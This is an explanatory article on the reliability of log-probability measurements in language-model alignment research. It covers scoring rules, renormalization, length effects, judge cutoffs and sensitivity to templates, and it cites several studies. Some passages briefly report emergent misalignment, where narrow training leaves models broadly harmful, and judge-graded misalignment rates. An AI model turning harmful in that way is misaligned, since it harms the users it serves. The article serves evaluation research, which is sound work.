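# How reliable are log-probability measurements of what language models believe and do?

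## What a log-probability is and how alignment researchers use it

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A chatbot writes by using those probabilities to pick a continuation, adding it to the text and repeating. Researchers can also read the probabilities directly, without having the model write anything. If a model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no" after a question, they may take the difference as a sign of what the model believes or would do. Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems behave as their developers intend, use these readings to look for beliefs, biases and harmful tendencies.

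Log-probabilities take little compute to measure, and they come with many decimal places. That precision doesn't show how far to trust them, because a researcher can ask a model the same question in many ways, and each way gives different numbers.

### From tokens to a margin

Models handle text in tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, a model outputs a next-token distribution, which is one probability for every token in the vocabulary, all of them adding up to 1. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones already in place:

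$$P(r \mid c) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(r_t \mid c, r_{<t})$$

Here $c$ is the text before the reply, $r_t$ is the reply's token number $t$, and $r_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it.

Suppose the text so far is "You missed a deadline. What went through your mind?" and a researcher wants to compare two short replies. The numbers are invented, and each word counts as one token.

| Reply | First token | Second token, given the first | Whole reply | Log-probability (nats) |
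|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I failed" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.020 | −0.916 − 2.996 = −3.912 |
| "It happens" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.030 | −2.303 − 1.204 = −3.507 |

The last column shows the log-probability, which is the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which helps because the product for a long reply soon becomes too small for a computer to store. A log-probability is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text.

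The margin is the log-probability of one answer minus that of a contrasting answer. For "I failed" against "It happens", the margin is −3.912 − (−3.507) = −0.405 nats. Since e^(−0.405) is 0.67, "I failed" is two thirds as probable as "It happens". When the two answers are "yes" and "no", the margin is also their log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. When the first answer is misaligned and the second is aligned, it is a misalignment margin.

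Researchers need a rule for scoring replies, and even in this toy case the choice of rule can change which reply scores higher. The first token of "I failed" is four times as probable as the first token of the other reply, but the whole reply is only two-thirds as probable. Length also matters, because each extra token multiplies the reply's total probability by a number no larger than 1.

### Models, items, templates and judges

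Language models are usually first trained only to predict text, which produces a base model. Further training to follow instructions and answer as an assistant turns it into an instruction-tuned model. A base model's log-probabilities describe how a document like the one in the prompt might continue, while an instruction-tuned model's describe how the assistant might answer.

A test consists of items, each a single question or scenario. A template is the wording and layout used to present an item to the model, including any system prompt (an opening instruction that sets the model's role). For example, one template could introduce an item with "Is the statement true?" and another could introduce the same item with "True or false?"

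The main alternative to reading probabilities is to grade answers that the model writes. The grader is now often a second language model with a marking scheme, called a judge. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built such a test in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* for models that become broadly harmful after narrow training. They sampled ten answers to each open-ended prompt, and two judges graded every answer from 0 to 100.

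### Six replies and no writing

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, October 2026) makes extensive use of the probability method. The study is based on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In that theory, a core belief about the self, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's immediate thoughts, and also how they cope, what they notice and how they explain events. The researchers wanted to know whether a language model trained only on the immediate thoughts would also acquire the core belief and its other effects.

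The researchers trained six versions of each of ten instruction-tuned models, which had publicly downloadable weights and ranged from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. Each version was trained on one belief: worthless, unlovable, incapable, worthy, lovable or capable. The training data for each version was about 340 short reactions to everyday events. The events and the questions about them were the same for all six beliefs, and only the reactions differed.

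The test had 96 clinician-written items, twelve for each of eight levels of Beck's model. An item gives a situation, a question and six first-person replies, one per belief. The software put the situation and the question into a conversation, under a system prompt that cast the model as an ordinary person talking with a counselor. It then scored each reply as though the model had given it:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\ln P(r \mid c)}{n}$$

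This is the length-normalized log-likelihood, or the average log-probability per token, where $P(r \mid c)$ is the probability of the whole reply and $n$ is the number of tokens in it. A ten-token reply with a total log-probability of −20 nats scores −2.0. A fifteen-token reply with a total of −27 nats scores higher, at −1.8, even though the whole reply is far less probable. The reply with the highest score counted as the model's choice. The model didn't generate any text, and the prompt never listed the six replies together.

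The main result comes from 60 items at the five levels that the training material did not cover. One of six replies always wins, so the average share per belief before training is 16.7% by construction. After training, the trained belief's share was between 31% and 41%, a rise of 14.4 points in the weakest model and 23.9 in the strongest. Wu and colleagues also trained versions of three of the models on emotionally neutral reactions, and these did not show the same pattern. This is good evidence against the possibility that any training of this kind would have moved the scores.

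They also report a change in behavior. On factual questions that both versions answered correctly, the "incapable" version was 2.7 to 5.6 times as likely as the "capable" one to answer "I don't know". The researchers measured this by adding "I don't know" to the listed options and reading its probability, so no model actually typed the words. The evidence about belief and the evidence about behavior therefore both come from measured probabilities.

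### Why researchers choose such scores

Much of the appeal of log-probabilities is that they don't require a judge model to grade answers. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) regraded the same answers under different settings to see how much a misalignment rate depends on the grading. They counted an answer as misaligned if its alignment grade fell below 30. For one model, trained on legal data, also counting grades of exactly 30 raised the rate from 26.87% to 42.00%. For another model's answers, replacing the judge GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini raised the rate from 3.72% to 8.02%.

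Part of the remedy was itself a log-probability measurement. Gupta and colleagues read the probabilities of the judge's 20 most likely grade tokens and averaged the grades, weighted by those probabilities, instead of taking the single grade the judge would write. The legal model's rate was then 32.71% under either version of the rule. Domingues and colleagues similarly take their judges' grades from the first-token probabilities. Some of the questions about log-probabilities therefore also apply, indirectly, to many "judged" results.

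Log-probabilities also avoid sampling noise. Sampled answers vary from run to run, but the model's distribution stays the same apart from small numerical differences between machines, so researchers can detect small changes in it. Suppose training raises the probability of a reply from 2% to 3%. The log-probability rises by 0.405 nats, which one measurement before training and one after will show. Detecting the same change by counting sampled answers would take roughly 3,800 answers from each version, according to a standard power calculation (5% significance, 80% power).

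Log-probabilities are also differentiable, so a researcher can compute how a tiny change in any of the model's weights or internal activations would change the score. This helps in tracing a tendency to its source inside the network, or in training against it. A count of written answers is not differentiable. Neither is the headline figure from Wu and colleagues, because it counts a reply that wins by 0.01 nats the same as one that wins by 2.

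A drawback is that someone has to write the candidate replies, and the model might never produce any of them unprompted. The difference between two sentences' log-probabilities is well defined even when both sentences are very improbable.

### Which models still expose log-probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can compute the log-probability it assigns to any text, which the six-reply method requires. Companies that sell access to models over the internet decide what to return, and most now return little log-probability information.

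Whether OpenAI provides log-probabilities depends on the model and on a setting called reasoning effort, which controls how much working the model does before it answers. The migration rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* require developers to remove the log-probability parameters from a request unless that setting is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so researchers cannot get log-probabilities from those two. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, the log-probabilities cover only tokens that the model outputs, with at most 20 alternatives at each position. A researcher can compare "yes" with "no" as a first token if both are in the top 20, but cannot use this interface to submit six finished replies for scoring, the method used in the study of first-person reactions.

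OpenAI did not provide log-probabilities for the older GPT-5 mini, which it lists for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Gupta and colleagues note that this restriction kept them from requesting the model's log-probabilities, so they had the steadier weighted grades for only one of their two judges. Access has been patchy for some models in between. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* could get the log-probability of GPT-5.2's chosen token, but they got a server error when they requested two or more alternatives, and calculating a margin requires two.

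Anthropic offers an interface that lets software written for OpenAI's models call Claude. According to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the interface ignores requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field of the response empty.

*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Later, in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, developers reported that requests for them to the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews had stopped working that day. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, whether this was a bug, and the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log-probabilities.

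As a result, evidence about log-probability scores comes disproportionately from open-weight models, and a published measurement on a closed model may be impossible to repeat a few months later, with the original template or any other.

### Reliability, validity and the other template

A measurement is reliable if it doesn't change with conditions that shouldn't matter, and valid to the extent that it reflects what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms on tile and 74 on carpet for the same person is unreliable. If it shows 74 on every floor for someone who weighs 70, it is reliable but wrong. Validity depends on the claim as well as the device, so a flawless scale is a valid measure of weight but a poor measure of fitness.

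Reliability is how consistent a score is across equally acceptable measurement conditions, such as different templates. Validity is how well the score reflects the belief or tendency the researcher says it measures.

Wu and colleagues tested the reliability and validity of their inventory in people. They gave a 48-item Chinese version to 515 adults and counted the negative replies each person chose. The count had a reliability of 0.91, measured as consistency across items, where the maximum is 1. To test validity, they compared the count with established questionnaires and found correlations of −0.56 with self-esteem and 0.51 with depressive symptoms. These are respectable results for a questionnaire, but they describe differences among people and don't show that the inventory works equally well on a language model.

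The researchers checked the models more directly by repeating the test with no system prompt and with "You are a helpful assistant." The shift towards the trained belief shrank to between 44% and 88% of its original size, but in every model and every setting, the trained belief still won more often than chance among the three beliefs of its sign. Training therefore moves the scores towards the belief even when the template changes in this way, but any report of how far it moves them needs to include the template.

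A claim about the models before training would have been less reliable, because the most-chosen belief changed with the system prompt in six of the ten. For Qwen3.5-9B, the most common reply under the counselor prompt was "incapable", at 28% of items. Without a system prompt, the most common reply was "worthy", also at 28%, and "incapable" fell to 13%, so two careful researchers could have reached opposite conclusions about the model's beliefs about itself.

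As another check on validity, Wu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to score every reply after the bare instruction "Say something." and subtracted that score from the reply's score in the test item. The shift fell from more than 20 points to 6.1 and was no longer specific to the trained belief, so training had mostly changed how probable such sentences were in any situation. A core belief might be expected to behave this way, since a person who feels incapable feels so everywhere. But the model may only have become more likely to produce a certain kind of sentence, and a steadier score would not show which explanation is right.

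Three system prompts are also a small sample of what could have varied. Someone else could have phrased the 96 questions, worded the replies or laid out the conversation differently without a reviewer objecting. The same is true of nearly every published log-probability result, and most of them don't show whether the conclusion would hold with another acceptable template.

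## How token probabilities are turned into a score

At each position a model outputs tens of thousands of probabilities, which a researcher has to reduce to one number. The misalignment benchmark by Domingues and colleagues offers four ways to score a model. The first uses a judge to grade free text. The second lists an aligned and a misaligned reply under the letters A and B and compares the probabilities of the letters. The third compares the average log-probabilities of the two full replies. The fourth gives the model a partial reply that stops just where an aligned and a misaligned answer would diverge. The last three need no judge and all use the same model's probabilities, but they can still disagree because each score is also affected by things unrelated to misalignment.

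### The first answer token

The simplest score is the probability of one answer token at the position where the answer should start:

$$s_{\text{first}} = p(\text{yes} \mid c)$$

As before, $c$ is the text so far. This score takes little compute and works with interfaces that return only a short list of likely tokens. It is misleading when the model would start its reply with something other than the answer. For example, a model that would write "Well, yes" gives "yes" a low probability as the first token.

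Scoring an answer by its first token also goes wrong when several answers start with the same token. A vocabulary may split "umbrella" into "um" and "brella", and "um" could start other words. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) therefore multiplies the probability of "um" by the probability of "brella" given "um".

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found a more damaging case in G-Eval, a prompt for grading texts with a language model. When they put a space before each of the five possible ratings, the probability on the ratings' first tokens rose from about 0.00001 to 0.994 for Qwen3-4B. But the first token was now the space, which all five ratings shared, so every document got the same score on each of the seven models they tried.

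### "Yes" against "no"

To compare answers fairly, researchers often renormalize. They divide the probability of one answer by the total probability of all the permitted answers:

$$s_{\text{norm}} = \frac{p(\text{yes} \mid c)}{p(\text{yes} \mid c) + p(\text{no} \mid c)}$$

Renormalizing divides the probability of "yes" by the option mass, which is the total probability on the permitted answers. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, the score is 0.75. If "yes" has 0.0003 and "no" has 0.0001, the score is also 0.75, although this model would almost always write something else. The option mass is 0.40 in the first case and 0.0004 in the second, and renormalizing discards this difference.

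Option mass is often well below 1. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) gave models sentences about drawing a marble from a bag of two colors and added up the probability on the two color words. The total averaged 0.30 to 0.54 in base models of the time and 0.54 to 1.00 in instruction-tuned ones. Low totals are expected in base models because they have many reasonable ways to continue a sentence, but a renormalized score for a base model may therefore describe less than half of what the model would write.

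Guo and colleagues studied a case where the permitted answers received almost no probability. They quoted a multiple-choice reading question that ended with an instruction to answer A, B, C or D. They then asked the model how many of a hundred readers would answer correctly, and permitted the replies 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. In one example, Qwen3-4B gave nearly all its probability to the letter A, because it was answering the quoted question first. The five permitted numbers together held only about 0.000000000005 of the probability, but renormalizing over them still produced a neat forecast.

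The researchers checked these forecasts against whether a reader model got each question right. They measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC averaged 0.493 over three Qwen3 models. They then started the model's reply with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token. The typical option mass rose above one half on all nine models they tested, and the average AUC on the Qwen3 models rose to 0.615. However, the forecasts' squared error was still slightly worse than that of always predicting 50%.

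A renormalized score can be informative even when the option mass is tiny, as an example from the same paper shows. The software library lm-polygraph estimates a model's confidence in its own answer by asking the model whether the answer is true and reading the log-probability of "True". On trivia questions, "True" and "False" together typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability, and the library's score had an AUC of 0.473. Renormalizing "True" against "False" raised the AUC to 0.860. A low option mass is therefore a reason to check a score against something else, but it doesn't show that the score is wrong.

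Closed models make the check harder, because an interface may return only the 20 most probable tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which asks models to answer values surveys, keeps the answer letters that appear among those 20, gives each missing letter a capped share of the leftover probability, and then renormalizes. If no usable letter appears, it records equal probabilities for every option. A model that was about to write something else then gets the same result as a model that gives every option equal probability.

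### What label-set normalization does to calibration

A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at other confidence levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error, where zero is a perfect score. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band.

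The confidence can be either the raw or the renormalized probability of the answer's label, and papers report both under the same name. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) compared the two definitions across five instruction-tuned models and five test sets with five prompts each, which makes 125 combinations of 500 questions each. Switching definitions changed the calibration error by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme combination, Mistral-7B judging the sentiment of film reviews, the same outputs had an error of 0.891 (terrible calibration) by one definition and 0.066 (quite good) by the other.

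Some of that average came from an inconsistency in the audit's software, which used one rule to find the model's answer and another to decide whether it was correct. With a single rule for both, the average change fell to 0.114 and the median to 0.017. The choice hardly matters in most combinations, but it changes the error by more than 0.20 in 18.4% of them. The biggest changes came with prompts that contained worked examples or asked for a different output format, where the model gives a lot of probability to tokens that aren't labels.

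Karmakar and Chatterjee prefer the renormalized version for comparing papers. That seems reasonable for measuring how sure the model is, given that it picks one of these labels. The raw version measures how likely the model is to output that label at all.

### Several spellings of one answer

"Yes", "yes" and "yes" with a space in front are usually three different tokens. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 0.25 with the space and 0.25 without it, and "no" has 0.40 in a single form. If we count only one form of each word, "no" wins, and "yes" gets 0.38 after renormalizing. If we add up the forms first, "yes" gets 0.56. The scores for "yes" and "no" sum to 1 either way, so a reader can't tell from them that the first method left out half of the probability of "yes".

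Lovering and colleagues added up the probabilities of each answer's forms with and without a capital and a leading space. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, added up the probabilities of the forms with and without the space, then renormalized. Lin also kept the total from before renormalizing, to record how much probability each model assigned to the permitted answers. This takes almost no extra effort and avoids most of the problems described so far.

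Synonyms are harder to handle than variant spellings, because a list of spellings of "umbrella" won't include "parasol", which may be as good an answer. One remedy in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* is to sample 100 words from the model and group those with similar meanings, but this relies on sampling again.

### Whole replies and their length

Scoring a full reply avoids relying on the first token. The simplest score is the reply's log-probability, $\ln P(r \mid c)$, summed over its tokens. According to *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark for Italian, the testing software lm-evaluation-harness uses this sum for its basic multiple-choice accuracy. However, longer replies have lower sums, and even tiny differences in length can matter when two sentences are nearly the same. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) compares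 correct sentences with incorrect ones, and the correct forms for addressing a person are on average 0.46 tokens longer than the incorrect ones. A model could fail such an item because the right ending takes an extra token, so the study reports results both with and without a correction for length.

The usual correction, which Wu and colleagues applied to their six replies, is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, giving $\ln P(r \mid c) / n$. This introduces a bias towards replies with predictable endings. For example, a ten-token reply with a sum of −20 nats has an average of −2.0. Adding a full stop to which the model gives a probability of 0.95 lowers the sum slightly, to −20.05, but improves the reply's score by raising the average to −1.82.

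Others divide the log-probability by the number of characters or bytes, so that the score depends less on how the tokenizer splits words. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, still correlated with length after division by bytes. In *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026), dividing by characters often worked better than dividing by tokens on two test sets, but for some trained models dividing by tokens worked better. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) tries three normalizations and reports the highest result. That may be acceptable for finding out what a model is capable of, but choosing a bias or misalignment score this way would overstate it.

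A reply can also score well because it is a common sentence. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) describes a correction for this, pointwise mutual information, which subtracts the reply's log-probability after some neutral text $c_0$:

$$s_{\text{PMI}} = \ln P(r \mid c) - \ln P(r \mid c_0)$$

Wu and colleagues made this kind of correction by subtracting the score each reply received after the neutral prompt "Say something.", and most of their effect disappeared. The result depends on which text is chosen as neutral, and the correction also removes any real tendency that appears in every context.

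Each of these formulas scores only one particular wording of an answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rewrote the answer options of school science questions and compared each original with its best-scoring paraphrase. For one small model on an English test, the log-likelihood of wrong options rose by 1.79 and that of right options by 1.50, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. On a harder test in Spanish, right options gained slightly more than wrong ones (1.83 against 1.71), and accuracy rose by 4.0 points. Accuracy changed with the small difference between the two gains. The gains themselves are weak evidence of what the model knows, because right and wrong options both improved.

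### Margins

A margin, $m = s(r^{+}) - s(r^{-})$, is the score of a reply of interest minus the score of a contrasting reply, so anything that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. The score $s$ may be the sum of the token log-probabilities or their average, and readers need to know which. For two 50-token replies, a margin of 0.1 nats per token is 5 nats in total, which makes the reply of interest about 148 times as probable as the other.

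The misalignment margin can rise without the misaligned reply becoming more probable. Suppose the misaligned reply scores −40 nats and the aligned one −30 before training, and they score −40 and −35 afterward. The margin has risen by 5 nats, but only because the aligned reply lost probability, perhaps to aligned replies in a different style. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) guards against misreading such a rise by reporting the misaligned half of the margin separately where the data allow it.

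Researchers who study training often take the difference between two margins, one from the trained model and one from the model it started as:

$$\Delta m = m_{\text{trained}} - m_{\text{original}}$$

This removes any advantage one reply had from the start, such as simpler words. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) uses it with per-token averages, but cautions that the measure does not directly estimate how often a model writes misaligned text. To estimate that, the study samples and grades written answers.

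### When both opposites point the same way

The difference between two margins can also repair a flaw in how researchers measure stereotypes. The common method takes a sentence such as "Boys are good at math", swaps the group, and checks which version the model finds more probable. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, tried the same thing with the opposite trait. These are their per-token scores for the endings, from the base model Llama-3.1-8B:

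| Ending | After "Boys" | After "Girls" | Margin, boys against girls |
|---|---|---|---|
| "are good at math" | −3.15 | −2.82 | −0.33 |
| "are bad at math" | −3.26 | −2.78 | −0.48 |

Both margins are negative, so the model associates both endings with girls. Testing only the first sentence would suggest that the model links mathematical ability with girls, while testing only the second would suggest the reverse. Across nine models and four languages, Stepanova and colleagues found contradictions like this in 17 to 30% of stereotypes.

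Their remedy is to subtract one margin from the other:

$$B = (x_{\text{boys}} - x_{\text{girls}}) - (y_{\text{boys}} - y_{\text{girls}})$$

where $x$ is the score of "are good at math" and $y$ the score of "are bad at math". If the word "Girls" makes any such ending more predictable, the extra probability is in both margins and cancels. Here $B$ is −0.33 − (−0.48) = +0.15, so the model leans towards the familiar stereotype. The columns of the table show the same thing. After "Boys", "good" beats "bad" by 0.11, and after "Girls", "bad" beats "good" by 0.04.

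The method needs a real opposite for every trait. Stepanova and colleagues had language models write them, and native speakers accepted between 93.8% and 97.5% of those they checked. The sign of $B$ causes another problem, because stereotypes in opposite directions cancel when someone averages over many of them. For averages, the researchers propose a measure of strength without direction. For each group $g$, they renormalize the two endings against each other:

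$$q_g = \frac{e^{x_g}}{e^{x_g} + e^{y_g}}$$

They then compute the mutual information between group and trait, which is how much knowing the group helps in predicting the trait:

$$I = H(\bar{q}) - \frac{1}{K} \sum_{g=1}^{K} H(q_g)$$

$K$ is the number of groups, $\bar{q}$ is the average of the $q_g$, and $H(q) = -q \log_2 q - (1 - q) \log_2 (1 - q)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an outcome with probability $q$. The result lies between 0 and 1 bit. In the math example, $q$ is 0.527 for boys and 0.490 for girls, which gives about 0.001 bits. The corrected bias therefore has a direction but is extremely weak, which the sign alone would not have shown. The measure has the same weakness as every renormalized score, since the model might rarely write either ending. Its ranking of stereotypes is also only moderately stable across paraphrases.

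### The winner or the average

With several possible answers, the most common summary is the top-scoring choice:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\max_{i} \, s(r_i)$$

The share of items on which a given answer scores highest is then reported as an accuracy, a win rate or a misalignment rate. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores how far apart the answers' probabilities are. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* points out that a model's probability for the right answer can rise steadily during training while its accuracy stays flat until that answer overtakes the others. Conversely, when two answers are nearly tied, a trivial change flips the result.

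When the answers are ratings, researchers can take the probability-weighted average instead, where $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$:

$$\bar{k} = \frac{\sum_k k \, p_k}{\sum_k p_k}$$

*Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports a case in which ChatGPT rated an article 3 on a four-point scale, with 90% of the probability on 3 and 10% on 4. Weighting each score by its probability gives an average of 3.1. When the researchers repeated the query, the model again answered 3, but the probabilities were 82% and 18%, so the average was 3.18. The weighted average can differ when the written rating is the same, though some of these differences are just noise.

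The weighted average can also land on a rating to which the model gives little probability. Lin's raters scored interviews on eight symptoms of depression, each from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and a total of 10 or more counted as a positive screen. If a model gave the four ratings probabilities of 0.45, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.40, its top choice would be 0, but the average would be 1.4, which lies between the two least probable ratings. If all eight symptoms had these probabilities, the total would be 0 by the top-choice rule and 11.2 by the weighted average, so the patient would screen positive only under the weighted average.

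The denominator in the formula is the option mass, here the total probability on number tokens. Judges can often refuse to grade, but the code published with *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) discards a grade only if the number tokens hold less than 25% of the probability. It would still return a grade if a refusal held 70% and numbers held 30%.

### What a cutoff does

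Many misalignment studies turn a judge's grades into a rate by counting the answers below some cutoff. The rate can depend on whether a grade of exactly 30 counts, as it did for the model trained on legal data. Gupta and colleagues found the same for two models they had trained on odd but harmless material: unpopular tastes in art and music, and excrement-themed answers.

| Training data | 30 does not count | 30 counts | Weighted grades, either way |
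|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 26.87% | 42.00% | 32.71% |
| Unpopular tastes | 3.72% | 9.62% | 5.88% |
| Excrement theme | 3.15% | 6.78% | 4.52% |

About 15% of the legal model's answers must have received a grade of exactly 30. Judges tend to give round numbers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that its judge used only about ten different values, so a rate with a cutoff at 30 depends mostly on how often the judge gave exactly 30. Weighted grades are almost never exactly 30, which is why the last column doesn't depend on the rule.

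Weighting fixes the ties, but researchers still have to choose a cutoff, and they choose different ones. Gupta and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its alignment grade is below 30 and its coherence grade is above 50. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* also uses 30 for alignment but requires a coherence grade of at least 70. Tan and colleagues count answers with an alignment grade below 50 and drop those with a coherence grade below 30. The rates in these papers therefore can't be compared without regrading the answers.

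### Nats and percentages

A margin between "yes" and "no" converts into a renormalized probability like this:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

Probabilities and log-odds carry the same information, but equal changes in log-odds can be very different changes in probability. If a new template shifts the log-odds by 1 nat, a probability of 0.50 becomes 0.27 or 0.73, depending on the direction, while a probability of 0.99 becomes about 0.973 or 0.996. An item near 0.50 will therefore look far more sensitive to its template on the probability scale than an item near 0.99, even if the log-odds of both shifted by the same amount.

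The better scale depends on the question. Probability is better for estimating how often users would see a behavior, and the difference between 0.99 and 0.996 rarely matters there. Nats are more useful for a rare harmful reply. An increase of 1 nat raises a probability of 0.001 to 0.0027, which is too small a change to see on a chart of percentages but nearly triples the number of harmful replies.

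The scale also affects averages over items. Suppose a test has three items, with margins of +8, −1 and −1 nats in favor of the misaligned answer. The average margin is +2 nats, which suggests a strongly misaligned model. But the misaligned answer wins on only one of the three items, which suggests a mostly aligned model. The average probability of the misaligned answer is 0.51, close to even. A single extreme margin can dominate an average in nats, whereas a win rate counts every item equally. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how training texts shift a model's answers about animal welfare, reports both the win rate and the average margin, so readers can see whether the two agree.

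## How wording, layout and option order change the score

A score depends on the template as well as the scoring formula. Researchers can change a template without changing the question by altering its punctuation and spacing, paraphrasing it, relabeling the answers (1 and 2 instead of A and B), or listing the answers in a different order. Any of these changes can affect the score because a model computes each probability from all the text before it.

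The effect of changing the template depends on whether all models' scores shift by the same amount. If a new template lowers every model's score by five points, researchers who use it will misjudge the scores but still rank the models correctly. If it lowers one model's score by 45 points and another's by six, the ranking can change too.

### Punctuation and spacing

Spacing and punctuation just before the answer can change the score a lot. If a prompt ends in "Answer:", the next token is usually a word that begins with a space. If the prompt already ends in a space, that token would add a second space, so probability shifts to other tokens. Layout also matters because it indicates what kind of document the model is continuing, and a quiz tends to continue differently from a web forum.

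Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) published the best-known early measurement of these effects in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a grammar of prompt formats that varies the separators, spaces, capital letters and list numbering but not the words. They applied it to 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with the same worked examples in every format. They calculated most of their accuracies from log-probabilities, counting a question as right if the model gave the correct answer the highest probability among the valid options.

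The median gap between the best and worst of ten random formats per task was 7.5 accuracy points. The largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. In a task that asks for the type of stereotype in a passage, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing among the four types would score about 25%, so the format with colons had probably pushed the model towards one or two wrong labels, whatever the passage.

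Each gap is the difference between the best and worst formats tried, so it grows as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from ten formats to twenty would widen the gap by at least five points in about 17% of tasks. When they searched 320 formats per task, they found a median gap of 17.1 points for a compressed version of LLaMA-2-70B.

The effects were hard to predict. When the researchers changed a format in two small steps, accuracy moved in the same direction at both steps about a third of the time, as it would if the scores were randomly shuffled. Performance across formats was only weakly correlated between models, so a format that suited one model often didn't suit another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the trailing model led by at least two points in a different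 format. Both leads were statistically significant in 76% of those reversals, so a significance test on a single format gives little protection against them.

All of these models are now old, but the study also found a reason to expect some sensitivity to format in any model. A simple classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt used from LLaMA-2-7B's internal state at the end of the prompt, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks tested. The model computes its answer from that same state.

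### Paraphrase

A paraphrase changes the words the model can connect with each answer. It can also differ from text the model has memorized, since the original wording of a published test may be in the training data.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. They gave 34 models the original and paraphrased questions and took the most probable token as the answer. On average, a model's answer changed with the wording on 15 to 30% of the questions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one did better.

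The ranking of the models hardly changed. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was above 0.9 on all six tests, so most of the change in scores was shared by the models. However, the models' average accuracies ranged from 24% to 87%, and a shift of a few points seldom reorders models that are so widely spread. The result is less reassuring for alignment researchers, who often compare versions of one model that differ by only a few points.

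Six of the 34 models had almost identical accuracies on every test, close to chance. They were probably choosing the same option number every time, which would make their answers perfectly consistent but uninformative. Among models of up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), but among larger models they were more accurate (0.79).

Counting changed answers misses changes in probability that leave the answer the same. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure the log-probabilities directly. They put $N$ versions of a prompt to a model, collect its $N$ responses, and compute how much the log-probability of each response changes when they swap in another version of the prompt:

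$$\psi = \underset{i \neq j}{\text{mean}} \; \frac{\left| \ln P(y_j \mid x_i) - \ln P(y_j \mid x_j) \right|}{n_j}$$

Here $x_i$ is version $i$ of the prompt, $y_j$ is the model's response to version $j$, and $n_j$ is the number of tokens in that response. The mean covers every pair of different versions. These are the results for the base model Llama-3-8B:

| Change to the prompt | Multiple-choice questions | Open-ended requests |
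|---|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 0.086 | 0.123 |
| Paraphrase | 0.110 | 0.249 |
| New template | 1.106 | 0.150 |

A value of 1.106 means that the probability of a response typically changed by a factor of about three per token. Templates mattered far more than paraphrases on multiple-choice questions for all eight models, but paraphrases mattered more on open-ended requests for seven of the eight. One likely reason is that a new multiple-choice template can change the form of the expected answer, say from "A" to "1", so the old response no longer fits.

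### Answer labels

The probability a model gives an answer letter, such as A or B, depends on both the answer the letter stands for and the model's general tendency to output that letter. "A" and "I" are also ordinary English words, so labels aren't equally likely to begin with. In one task from Sclar and colleagues, changing the labels on two sentences from I and II to A and B raised accuracy from 36.0% to 61.4%.

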